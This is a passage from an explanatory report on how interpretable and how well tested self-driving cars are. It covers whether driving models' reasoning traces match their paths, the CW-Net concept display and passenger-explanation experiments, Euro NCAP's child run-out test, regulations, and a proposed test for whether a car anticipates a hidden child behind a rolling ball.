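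A small effect is not entirely bad, because the car should rely on its cameras if the text describes a clear road while the cameras show a pedestrian. The experiment therefore can't fully distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that sensibly rejects false reasoning. Blanking the cameras is also so drastic that the effect of almost any other change would look small by comparison.

Manalu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by leaving the words unchanged and checking whether the path matched them. Alpamayo 1.5's output described a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, but its path ended on that side in only 71, slightly worse than a coin toss. The path from AutoVLA, another team's driving model, matched its words in 66 of 74 scenes on the same dataset and 187 of 202 on a different one.

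The test may make Alpamayo look worse than it is. Many of its sideways movements are "nudges", in which the car moves over slightly to pass something and then returns. Manalu and colleagues looked at where the path ended, up to 6.4 seconds later, when the car might already have moved back. A slight bend in the road could then determine whether the movement counted as left or right. It would be fairer to check the greatest sideways movement along the path, measured from the centre of the lane. Some of the mismatches are probably real, though, because the researchers also inspected individual scenes and found paths that didn't follow the stated manoeuvre.

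The explanations did change with what was visible. When Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object that a trace had named, the new trace no longer mentioned it, though the new path didn't always match the new trace. This suggests that the explanations are a better guide to what the model has detected than to what the car will do.

Other results conflict. Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 several contradictory explanations for one scene, and its path never changed. But *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that a separate study, VLADriveBench, found in simulation that the model's reasoning did shape its actions. A single scene is weak evidence against an average over 349 events. VLADriveBench also compared the model's words with whether the car sped up, slowed down or kept its speed. Alpamayo's words may therefore be a better guide to its speed than to its steering, and speed matters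 more when a child is behind a parked car.

Taken together, these results suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's words have some influence on its path but don't determine it. Training might strengthen the link. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward for reasoning that makes the model more confident in its own path. In simplified form:

reward = log(probability of the path given images and words) − log(probability of the path given images alone)

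A positive value means that the words carry information about the path. But a trace that contained only "slowing down", with no reason, could still receive this reward. Its words would match the action without showing whether the child had factored into the model's decision.

### Keeping track of a hidden cyclist

In an older approach, the program can reach a conclusion only by reasoning from explicit facts and rules. In 2021 Mehul Bhatt of Örebro University in Sweden and colleagues combined this kind of reasoning with neural networks that detect objects. Their method can work out that a cyclist who disappears behind a car is still there and will reappear, Automotive Testing Technology International reported.

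The method uses abduction, or finding the explanation that best fits the observations. If a cyclist's track ends at the edge of a parked car, the most likely explanation is that the car is hiding her. The program keeps a record of her and predicts that she will reappear on the other side. It can also output the reason the car braked, and an engineer can remove the fact about the cyclist and see whether the decision changes. Because the rules are explicit, the images can't affect the conclusion except through the stated reason.

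Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 take in four images from each camera, covering just 0.4 seconds, so a cyclist hidden for two seconds is missing from all of them. If the ball rolls across the lane and under a parked car a second before the child appears, the model may have no image of the ball left by the time it sees the child. CogDriver's model has a memory that carries information about objects forward from earlier images, and adding it reduced the average path error from 0.38 to 0.34 metres. But that memory consists of learned numbers, so nobody can simply look up whether the cyclist is in it.

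Bhatt's method would have suited the crash in San Francisco, where Cruise's software lost track of the woman who fell in front of the car. The child behind the parked car is different because no sensor has detected her. A symbolic program could infer her from the ball only if someone had given it a rule connecting the two, and it would need similar rules for other cues. A language model might help by suggesting these rules in advance, when it has no time limit. Engineers could check them, and a symbolic program could then apply them on the road without having to write a sentence before the car slowed down.

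## Telling people what the car has seen

Another way to narrow the interpretability gap is to correct what people expect of the car without changing how it drives. Someone who knows what the software is responding to can predict the car better, even if the software still misses things a person would notice. Psychologists call a person's idea of how a machine behaves a mental model. A wrong mental model of a self-driving car can last a long time, because the car often does the right thing for a reason that nobody on board would guess.

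### Making a decision pass through named concepts

Most research on explaining self-driving cars has used simulators or surveys. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) tested their method, CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), on a real car. They work mainly at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional.

The original planner receives a list of objects from the perception system and generates 146 possible paths. It turns each path and its surroundings into a string of numbers, then uses the string to score how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do. It learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving. The car follows the path with the highest score, but nobody can tell from the numbers why that path scored higher than the others.

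CW-Net changes only the scoring. If *z* is the string of numbers for one path, then:

original planner: score = *R*(*z*)

with CW-Net: score = *R*′(*C*(*z*))

*R* is the original scoring step. *C* is a classifier that reduces *z* to one number for each named concept, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". *R*′ is a new scoring step that receives only those numbers. A screen in the car shows the numbers for the chosen path as percentages.

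The researchers left the rest of the network as it was. They trained the classifier on labelled scenes, and trained the new scoring step to pick the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, the two versions differed by less than 1 per cent on every measure of driving. (Motional's own account, Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, presents this as a comparison with top driving algorithms, but the figure compares the planner with itself.)

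Kenny and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful when the concepts in it directly determine what the car does. CW-Net's main design guarantees this because the scoring step uses only those concepts as input. With a reasoning trace, the stated reason can differ from the one that determined the path.

An explanation can be faithful to the planner and still be wrong about what is on the street. Averaged over the concepts, the classifier found 77 per cent of the cases where a concept applied in scenes held back from training, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the classifier as identifying concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, which those figures don't support. A high reading for "close to another vehicle" therefore means the planner is scoring paths as if a vehicle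 were close, whether or not one is.

Some of the concepts also explain very little. In one version, five of the eight describe the car's own movement, such as turning left or stopping. A passenger who wonders why the car has stopped learns nothing from a high reading for "stop".

### The traffic cone

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver, an engineer and a researcher on board. They set only a rough plan for each day and waited for the car to surprise the driver. Drivers said why they thought the car had acted as it did, before and after considering the display, and predicted what it would do if something changed.

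At one spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver believed the cone was the reason. But the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team tested the driver's explanation by removing the cone. The car still stopped in the same place, with a similar reading and change in speed.

The stop was a false alarm either way, but the driver's original belief would have led them to wrongly expect trouble at other cones and no trouble here once this cone was gone. The display didn't show why the planner treated an empty stretch of track as if it contained a stopped vehicle, which an engineer would need to know to fix the problem.

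Another episode was more worrying because the car seemed to behave well. It stopped for a cyclist every time, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the planner to receive cyclist detections. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

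The display's low reading made the driver suspicious and therefore more careful, and the extra care was justified. MIT News credits the display with revealing the fault, but the researchers found the cause afterwards.

The dashboard also had a map of what the perception system had detected. The cyclist was presumably on it, so a driver who looked only at the map would have felt reassured. Visualisations like Waymo's have the same limitation, because a passenger can easily assume that the car is acting on everything shown.

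In the remaining episode, the car got stuck just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, while the display showed the parked vehicles nearby as the cause. When the driver moved the car away from them, it set off again. This test used a simpler design in which the classifier ran alongside the original scoring step without affecting it. The explanation was apparently correct, but it wasn't causally faithful by the researchers' definition, so moving the car was the only way to check it.

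These episodes show that the display can correct a driver, but there are only three, and there was no comparison group of drivers without the display. Kenny and colleagues therefore ran two larger studies online.

### Predicting the car from a video

In the first study, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three track episodes. For each one, they judged two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence. They then watched the recording again with CW-Net's readings and answered the same questions.

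Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts improved at judging the reasons. "Improved" includes becoming more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions. However, everyone saw the recordings first without the readings and then with them, and the readings came close to naming one of the two reasons people could choose from. The result mainly shows that people without special training can use the display.

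The second study had a proper comparison group. After attention checks, 51 people who saw CW-Net's readings and 48 who saw only the car's speed and steering remained. Each watched six clips of surprising behaviour and six of ordinary driving. After each clip, the screen went black, as in Crundall's hazard tests, and the viewer answered six two-choice questions. Four were about what the car had taken in, one was about why it had acted, and one was about what it would do if something changed.

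The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A positive number means that the people with explanations did better.

| Question | Surprising clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|
| What had the car taken in? | +1.29 | +0.09 |
| Why did it act? | +1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if something changed? | +0.61 | −0.14 |

Prediction is the most important of the three for the interpretability gap, and it improved the least. A difference of 0.61 means a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them about two times in three. The margin of error is wide, from 0.20 to 1.01.

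Kenny and colleagues report no statistically significant harm in the ordinary clips after correcting for multiple comparisons. But people given explanations did half a standard deviation worse at saying why the car had acted. With groups of this size, that drop would be significant if it were the only comparison, and it is almost as large as the gain in prediction for surprising clips. Perhaps the readings distracted people from an obvious reason or pointed them to a wrong one. Since most driving is ordinary, it might be better to leave the display blank until the car does something unexpected, though the software would then need a way to estimate what people expect.

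Another weakness of the clips is that the concepts on the screen hadn't caused any of the driving that people were trying to explain. The clips came from public roads in Las Vegas, where for safety reasons a person drove the car while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers chose moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track.

Viewers at home also had no other task. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers acknowledge on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display must not distract them. Nobody has yet shown that the explanations prevent crashes.

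### When detail exposes mistakes

A safety driver who learns that the planner has not accounted for a cyclist can slow down, but a robotaxi passenger can do very little. Researchers therefore often measure how explanations make passengers feel.

In *A transparency paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) expected vague explanations to make passengers feel safer by hiding the car's mistakes. They tested this with 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each person took three automated rides of about four minutes through the same simulated town, in varying order, while a voice announced what the car had detected and why it was acting.

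On one ride, the voice used only general words. A pedestrian was a "road user", anything from a bicycle to a car was a "vehicle", and a traffic light was a "traffic sign", with no colour given. On the other two rides, the voice used specific words. On one of these, it got 1 of 22 explanations wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, it got 12 of 24 wrong, for example by calling a pedestrian a cyclist or saying that a green light was switched off. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride, whatever the voice said.

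These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, along with how often people pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe:

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt significantly safer when the car's specific explanations were nearly always right than when they contained many errors. Vague explanations made people feel almost as safe, on average, as the accurate ones. The difference in safety between the vague ride and the ride with many errors was not significant, but a larger experiment might well have found that the vague ride felt safer. People were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others.

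The passengers' comments suggest why the errors mattered. They could check each announcement by looking at the street, and 25 of the 39 described the explanations on the error-filled ride as implausible. If the car called a pedestrian a cyclist, passengers couldn't know that the mistake didn't affect its driving, and could reasonably wonder what else it had got wrong. One passenger wrote that the errors "made me trust its judgement less". Another wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions.

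On the vague ride, by contrast, one passenger thought the general words showed a better understanding of the surroundings, because they were correct. Others found them unintelligible or badly timed.

Omeiza and colleagues acknowledge that an error rate of 50 per cent is unrealistic, and they didn't test any rate between 5 and 50 per cent. They also didn't include a ride without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped passengers.

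Feeling safe is different from having the right expectations. The errors in this experiment were harmless by design, so the passengers worried more than they needed to. The same worry would have been justified in the Uber car in Tempe, where each new label erased the record of the pedestrian's movement. On Motional's track, the display was useful because it made the safety driver less comfortable around the cyclist.

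Together, the two experiments suggest that one display won't suit everyone. A passenger screen based on CW-Net's readings as they are now would often show things that weren't there, and passengers might react as they did to the wrong announcements in the simulator. Engineers and safety drivers, however, want to see those errors. Hiding the errors from passengers would keep them calmer but leave their mental models wrong.

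### Two messages about a ball

Suppose a ball rolls out between parked cars, a robotaxi brakes, and its screen shows "stopping for object". This resembles the simulator's vague explanations. It is probably true, and it tells the passenger that the braking wasn't a random fault. "Slowing, child may follow" tells them much more about what the car will do next:

| What happens next | Prediction after "stopping for object" | Prediction after "slowing, child may follow" |
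|---|---|---|
| The ball rolls out of the lane | The car speeds up again | The car stays slow for a few seconds |
| The ball stops in the lane | The car waits or steers round it | The car waits, or passes very slowly |
| A plastic bag blows out further on | The car brakes again | The car probably carries on |

A passenger with only the first message might think the car was staying slow for no reason after the ball had gone. With the second, they would understand the delay even if no child appeared. That matters because, with the odds used earlier, five times out of six no child appears.

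But the second message helps only if it matches what the software does. A car that treats the ball as a generic obstacle will speed up as soon as the lane is clear. If its maker added "child may follow" because the phrase sounds reassuring, the passenger would expect caution that the car would not show, and the interpretability gap would be wider than if the screen had stayed blank.

CW-Net's guarantee would rule out that kind of decoration, but none of its concepts covers a ball or a hidden person. Adding a "child may follow" concept would require labelled examples, and the perception system would have to pass information about the ball to the planner. If it didn't, the concept's reading would probably stay near zero while the ball crossed the road. A near-zero reading would still be useful to a safety driver, who would know to brake without waiting for the car.

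The car's explanations could also be worded better. In *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze describe an earlier study that compared several kinds of explanation. Except in near misses, people who were told why the car had *not* done something else answered questions about its behaviour better than people who were told only why it had acted as it did. A passenger who sees a ball leave the lane will wonder why the car isn't speeding up, and "staying slow, a child may follow the ball" answers that. It also mentions the ball, so the passenger can check part of the explanation, though not whether a child is coming.

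Even a good message will often come too late to change what the passenger expects this time. "Slowing, child may follow" takes about a second and a half to say, and by then the child may already be in view. The message is more useful the next time a ball rolls into the road. It could also mislead, because a passenger who has heard it once may assume that the car understands children in general and will also slow down for an ice-cream van.

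A car that announced every small precaution would become tiresome, and some passengers in the simulator found the explanations repetitive after four minutes. Slowing from 25 to 21 mph for a ball may need no announcement. Passengers need one when they notice the braking but can't easily see the reason for it.

### People outside the car

Neither message reaches anyone outside the car. The driver behind sees brake lights but may not see the ball, and has to decide whether the robotaxi is pausing, stopping or about to set off again. A mistake could add to the rear-end collisions described earlier. A parent on the pavement can see the ball but doesn't know whether the car has detected it.

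Omeiza and Kunze include pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists and other drivers among the people who may need explanations, and suggest external displays for them, which could be lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car. The evidence that these displays help is still weak. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, studied how US residents perceived driverless cars they had encountered on public roads. The cars' behaviour, such as getting stuck, was associated with changes in people's behaviour around them, trust in them, and feelings of safety or frustration. Nordhoff and colleagues concluded that researchers still need to investigate whether external displays are necessary and whether they make encounters safer, more efficient or more comfortable.

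That makes the car's movement the better-supported signal for now. Slowing early and gently gives the driver behind more time. It also works for people who can't read or aren't looking at a display, which the child behind the parked car couldn't see anyway.

Designers would also have to choose an external display's message carefully. "Child may follow" might help the driver behind but confuse a pedestrian across the road. "Stopping" is clearer, but a pedestrian could take it as permission to cross, even though it applies to only one car and traffic in the next lane may be moving.

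Showing the cyclist on Motional's track a sign that read "cyclist detected" would have been riskier still. The sign would have been true, because the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the cyclist would probably have taken it to mean that the car was planning to stop. The planner was actually choosing paths that led to a collision.

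## Testing whether a car anticipates

A tester can find out whether a car anticipates a hidden child by showing it a cue and measuring its speed before the child appears. The closest existing test does not include a cue.

### Euro NCAP's child run-out test

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, drives a car past two parked vehicles while a child-sized dummy comes out from in front of them. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets the car's speed at 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph), by day and by night. The protocol describes the child as running, but the dummy moves at 5 km/h, which is walking pace.

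The score for each run depends on how fast the car is going if it hits the dummy. From 60 km/h, the scale is:

| Speed at impact | Colour | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Green | 100% |
| Up to 10 km/h | Yellow | 75% |
| 10–20 km/h | Orange | 50% |
| 20–30 km/h | Brown | 25% |
| Above 30 km/h | Red | 0% |

The scenario is worth 2.5 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. The manufacturer predicts a colour for each combination of speed and impact point, and the laboratory checks a few combinations chosen at random.

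A car can get full marks without anticipating anything. It passes about 1 metre from the parked vehicles, and the dummy's walk usually ends at the middle of its front. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the dummy walks 1.9 metres after coming out from behind the vehicles, which takes 1.37 seconds. The formula used earlier for the queue in Santa Monica, with the same 0.3-second delay and braking of 7 metres per second squared, gives the highest speed from which the car can stop:

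2 × 7 × (1.37 − 0.3) ≈ 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h

Braking at 8 metres per second squared, which the dry, high-grip track allows, raises this to just over 61 km/h, faster than any run in the test.

The result depends heavily on the child's pace. In one variation, where Euro NCAP accepts any colour except red, the dummy moves 3 km/h faster, and the same calculation gives a limit of 28 km/h. For a child running at 3 metres per second, the limit would be about 17 km/h, so fast braking would no longer be enough at most of the test speeds.

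The test also gives a car no credit for slowing early. Measurement starts half a second after the dummy reaches full speed, roughly 0.3 seconds before it comes into view. From then until the car's safety system intervenes, the car must stay within 1 km/h of the set speed. If it had already slowed for the parked vehicles, the run would presumably not count.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists further variations. The dummy can start closer or come out between the two parked vehicles, or the vehicles can swap places. These change the geometry, but none adds a ball or any other sign of a child. The main protocol also requires plain surroundings, without other people or objects that might disturb the sensors.

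This makes sense for a test of emergency braking in cars with a human driver, who is supposed to do the anticipating, but a robotaxi has to do it itself.

### What the rules require

The legal standards for driverless cars refer to a careful human driver, who would presumably slow down for a ball, but none of them appears to require testing how a car responds to such a cue.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government must set out the details in a statement of safety principles, and the Secretary of State decides whether to authorise a vehicle. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, tells drivers to take care when passing parked ice-cream vans because children may run into the road.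 An official could therefore reasonably ask a company to show that its car anticipates such hazards, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test this.

Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes two new United Nations texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, as the first global framework for such systems. Countries have to put them into effect through their own laws. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026, because countries had six months to object after receiving the draft in late July (United Nations, 2026). UN News (2026) had reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

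According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The company must show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes UN session reports in which the Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

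Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a requirement from the draft that the system "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task. Whether this covers the ball depends on what "relevant" means. A ball that will have left the lane before the car arrives is irrelevant to a planner that checks only for collisions, but it matters to a careful driver because a child may be running after it.

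The approval authority decides whether to accept the company's argument and may ask for demonstrations or more tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley expects the country will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations.

Companies may also get to choose how to define a careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance Britain proposed in May 2026, under which a manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard, either with a reference driver or by describing behaviour. One company's reference driver might slow down outside a school at drop-off time, while another's, like the one Waymo used for the Santa Monica crash, might react only once a child appears. An authority that accepted the second driver would not be testing for anticipation.

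The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules that cover hazards arising without a fault, such as a missed detection. National approval authorities or their technical services make the assessment. The rules divide traffic scenes into "nominal" (reasonably foreseeable and not critical) and "critical" (including conditions with an exceptionally low probability). A ball rolling into a residential street seems to be a nominal scene, because it is foreseeable and isn't critical until a child follows. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained about a draft, saying the listed tests focused on other vehicles and covered pedestrians and cyclists too little.

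ISO 21448 is an international engineering standard for the same kind of hazard, covering "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The ball example fits it well because a car that ignores the ball and hits the child may have no broken part or software bug if nobody specified that it should respond to a ball. Developers who follow the standard look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test them, and search for ones they haven't thought of. The ball isn't a compulsory test. The developer decides what to look for, perhaps with an outside assessor, and the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

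| Text | Must someone test a cue? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not under the Act itself | The Secretary of State |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Apparently not, but an authority may ask | The approval authority |
| ISO 21448 | Only if the developer identifies it as a hazard | The developer or an assessor |

This may become clearer when a UN working group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes a discussion of how to assess both SOTIF and the competent and careful driver.

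### A test for the ball

The following test is an illustration, and its numbers are assumed. A self-driving car approaches a row of parked cars at 25 mph, choosing its own speed. There is a gap between two of the parked cars. When the car is 27 metres from the gap, the tester starts one of four versions:

1. Nothing comes out.
2. A plastic bag crosses the lane.
3. A football crosses the lane, on the same path and at the same speed as the bag.
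4. The football crosses, and a child dummy follows.

The child would come into view when the car is 9 metres from the gap, so the tester records the car's speed at that point in every version. At 25 mph, the car gets there 1.6 seconds after the ball appears, and by then the ball has left the lane. That delay is close to the median interval that Liu and colleagues found between a cue and a visible hazard.

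The pass mark is 20 mph. From that speed, with the delay and braking assumed throughout, the car stops about 0.6 metres short of the child. To get down to 20 mph in time, it has to brake at only about 1.5 metres per second squared. Three different cars might produce these results:

| Version | Car that only reacts | Car that is always slow here | Car that anticipates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 mph | 20 mph | 25 mph |
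| Plastic bag | 25 mph | 20 mph | 25 mph |
| Ball | 25 mph | 20 mph | 20 mph |
| Ball, then child | 25 mph, hits at about 15 mph | 20 mph, stops | 20 mph, stops |

The comparison that matters is between the bag and the ball:

effect of the cue = speed after the bag − speed after the ball

Comparing how the car responds to the ball with how it drives on an empty road would show only that it slows for moving objects. A car that always drives slowly, perhaps because it allows for the parked cars, protects the child just as well as one that anticipates, but it doesn't respond to the ball. A tester should therefore report separately whether the car was slow enough and whether the cue changed its behavior.

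Versions 3 and 4 should give the same speed, because the child isn't visible yet. If the car is slower in version 4, it has probably detected the dummy or the equipment that moves it, and the tester needs to hide them better.

A car might also slow more for the ball than for the bag only because a ball is more solid. To check this, the tester could remove the parked cars and roll the same ball across the road again. A car that was allowing for a hidden child would have much less reason to slow, since it could see that nobody was there, while a car that brakes for solid objects would slow as much as before.

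Thirty runs of each version, in random order, would make 120 runs. The tester should count how many of the ball runs meet the pass mark rather than average their speeds. A car that slowed to 20 mph in half the runs and ignored the ball in the rest would average 22.5 mph, which looks like mild caution. If the car passes all 30, its failure rate is probably below one in ten, because a car that failed that often would pass all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence would take about 300 runs.

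The first two versions check for false alarms. In both, the car should stay above, say, 23 mph and never brake hard. The limit on hard braking matters more than the minimum speed because, by the threshold worked out earlier, slowing slightly for a bag does very little harm. Slowing for a ball with no child behind it doesn't count as a false alarm here, since that is the correct response in this test.

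But thirty runs with a bag can't show that false alarms are rare, because a car that brakes for a shadow once a month would almost certainly pass. Someone would also have to run the software on many hours of ordinary driving and count how often it slowed without a reason. Euro NCAP has a similar requirement alongside its criteria for head-on collisions. If a system cuts the car's speed by more than 35 km/h, the manufacturer must show that false alarms are rare in real driving, and Euro NCAP may check this with scenes in which the car should not brake.

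### Training to the test

If a regulator published this test, a developer could film hundreds of footballs rolling out between parked cars and train the software to slow down for them. That would be worth doing, because some children chase footballs, but the car might still ignore a tennis ball. The car could also learn to recognise something that exists only in the test, such as the cord that pulls the bag. Or the developer could mark the test street on the car's map as a place to drive slowly.

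Changing the cue makes this harder. Each new cue needs a matched version that looks similar but gives less reason to expect anyone:

| Cue | Matched version | What a careful driver might do |
|---|---|---|
| A child's scooter rolls into the road | A cardboard box of similar size slides out | Slow down |
| The door of a parked car opens slightly | The same car with its doors shut | Move over, or slow down if there is no room |
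| An ice-cream van is serving at the kerb | A delivery van of the same size is parked there | Slow down and stay slow until past it |

The tester has to measure the car's sideways distance from the door as well as its speed, because moving over may be better than slowing down. The ice-cream van is visible for much longer than a ball, so a car whose software reasons slowly could pass the van test but fail the ball test, even though it could make both inferences.

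The tester could publish some of the cues and keep others secret. If a car slows in 29 of 30 runs with the published cues but only 12 of 30 with the secret ones, it has probably learned the published cues without learning much about why they matter. The tester would need to keep inventing secret cues, because the car's cameras record each one and the developer can train on the recording. This would not be too difficult, since children leave many different things in the road.

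### Simulation and test tracks

At five minutes a run, 120 runs take ten hours, and they cover one cue at one speed in one kind of weather. A simulator can do thousands of runs overnight without putting anyone at risk. Under the UN rules, manufacturers are expected to use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and Sidley reports that authorities will judge whether a simulation is suitable evidence.

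A simulator that is good enough for testing emergency braking may be no use for testing anticipation. Some simulators skip the cameras and give the planner a list of objects. If that list, like Autoware's, has no class for balls, the planner can't connect a ball with a child. If an engineer adds a "ball" class for the test, the planner gets information that the real car might never have. The test therefore has to include the real perception software, running on simulated images and lidar data. Even then, an end-to-end network may respond differently to a simulated ball than to a real one.

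Test tracks can also give misleading results, because even a person might not expect a child to follow a ball across bare tarmac with no houses nearby. A network trained on real streets could fail to slow down on the track and still slow down properly in a residential area. The plain background that Euro NCAP requires would be a poor choice for this test, which needs pavements, front gardens and ordinary clutter.

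Euro NCAP's way of combining simulation with track tests would work well. A manufacturer can base its predictions on simulation or state them without it, and the laboratory then checks a sample on the track. If only one of three checks matches the prediction, a manufacturer whose simulation met Euro NCAP's requirements keeps a third of the points for that part of the test, while one that used no simulation gets none.

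In the ball test, a manufacturer could simulate 3,000 runs of each version, and the tester could repeat 30 of them on a track. If the car's speeds on the track match those in the simulation, the simulated results for rain or a different street become more believable. But 3,000 simulated runs are weaker evidence than 3,000 real ones, because any flaw in how the simulated ball looks affects every run.

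### Turning road incidents into test scenes

Inventing cues at a desk will miss some that matter, and real incidents can supply them. An engineer would take a recording, find the moment when the danger became visible and stop just before it, as Crundall did with the film clips for human drivers. The engineer would then make a matched version without the cue and compare how the car behaves in the two. Three of the incidents described earlier could become scenes like these:

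| Incident | Where the scene stops | Matched version | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2023 | After the woman stops in front of the Nissan, before it hits her | She keeps walking and clears both lanes | Whether the car eases off |
| Atlanta, 2025 | Before the school bus's signals come into view | An empty bus, with no children nearby | Whether the car waits |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Before the girl comes into view | The same queue on a Sunday, with no children or crossing guard | How fast the car passes the queue |

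Once the car slows down, it is no longer where the original car was at each moment, so replaying the recording isn't enough. The simulator has to generate the views from the car's new positions and model how other people would respond to a slower car.

Under the UN draft, manufacturers must monitor their cars in service, report safety-relevant events and use them to update their list of hazards. This will catch crashes and probably many near misses. It may not catch a car that passes a ball at 25 mph when no child follows, because nothing happens. With the odds used earlier, no child follows five times out of six. To find those cases, a company would have to search its recordings for balls, scooters and ice-cream vans and check what the car did. Complaints from passengers and other road users would also help, since they often describe something the software didn't register as a problem.

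Companies could learn from each other's incidents if they shared them. A UN task force on exchanging information about scenarios is due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But once every developer has a scenario, it becomes training material, so an independent tester should withhold some for testing.

Old test scenes remain useful after a car has passed them. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats retrained software as a new version that needs to be validated again. In August 2025, a Waymo release that changed how its cars forecast other road users' behaviour led them to drive off while school buses were still loading. Running a set of school-bus scenes before every release might have caught the problem.

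### When experts disagree about the right behaviour

Scoring a test requires knowing which responses are right, or at least which are wrong. In the ball example, most people would probably agree that the car should slow down, but perhaps not on how much. The New Zealand site for learner drivers recommends stopping until the road is safe, while a car can pass the test above at 20 mph.

Other everyday scenes are harder. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They showed the experts a video of a self-driving car coming up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The car may not cross the solid double yellow lines into the empty opposite lane, and no safe place to pass is in sight. The passenger will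 reach an important meeting on time, in 20 minutes, only if the car keeps its speed. Staying behind the cyclist the whole way would make the journey take 40 minutes.

The experts consistently put safety first but had no single ranking of the other priorities. Whether the car should obey the lines depended on the circumstances, and they weighed obeying them against delay, comfort and what the public would accept. Suryana and colleagues propose letting a car depart from a traffic rule, within limits, when following it strictly would undermine something more important.

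A car that puts safety first still has to choose between risks when it is behind the cyclist. Staying behind her is safest if the car keeps its distance, but the drivers queuing behind may lose patience and overtake dangerously. Crossing the lines gives her plenty of room, but the car might meet an oncoming vehicle that it couldn't see when it pulled out. Squeezing past inside the lane is probably the worst choice for her, although it obeys the lines and saves time.

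Suryana and colleagues found the experts through professional networks and referrals, and 18 of the 35 they contacted took part. The study is therefore a guide to how specialists reason, but it can't show what passengers or cyclists expect from a car. A regulator who wanted to narrow the interpretability gap would have to ask those groups too.

The same problem affects tests of anticipation. In one of the study's examples of an ambiguous situation, a car approaches a crosswalk with a limited view. Slowing down protects a pedestrian who may be hidden but delays everyone else. Suryana and colleagues describe the UN's existing reference drivers as covering simpler situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or braking ahead, where everyone benefits if the car avoids a crash.

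For scenes like the one with the cyclist, a tester could fail any car that squeezes past her and accept one that either waits or crosses the lines when the view is clear. The manufacturer would have to declare beforehand which of these its car will do and under what conditions, and the tester would check that the car does so.
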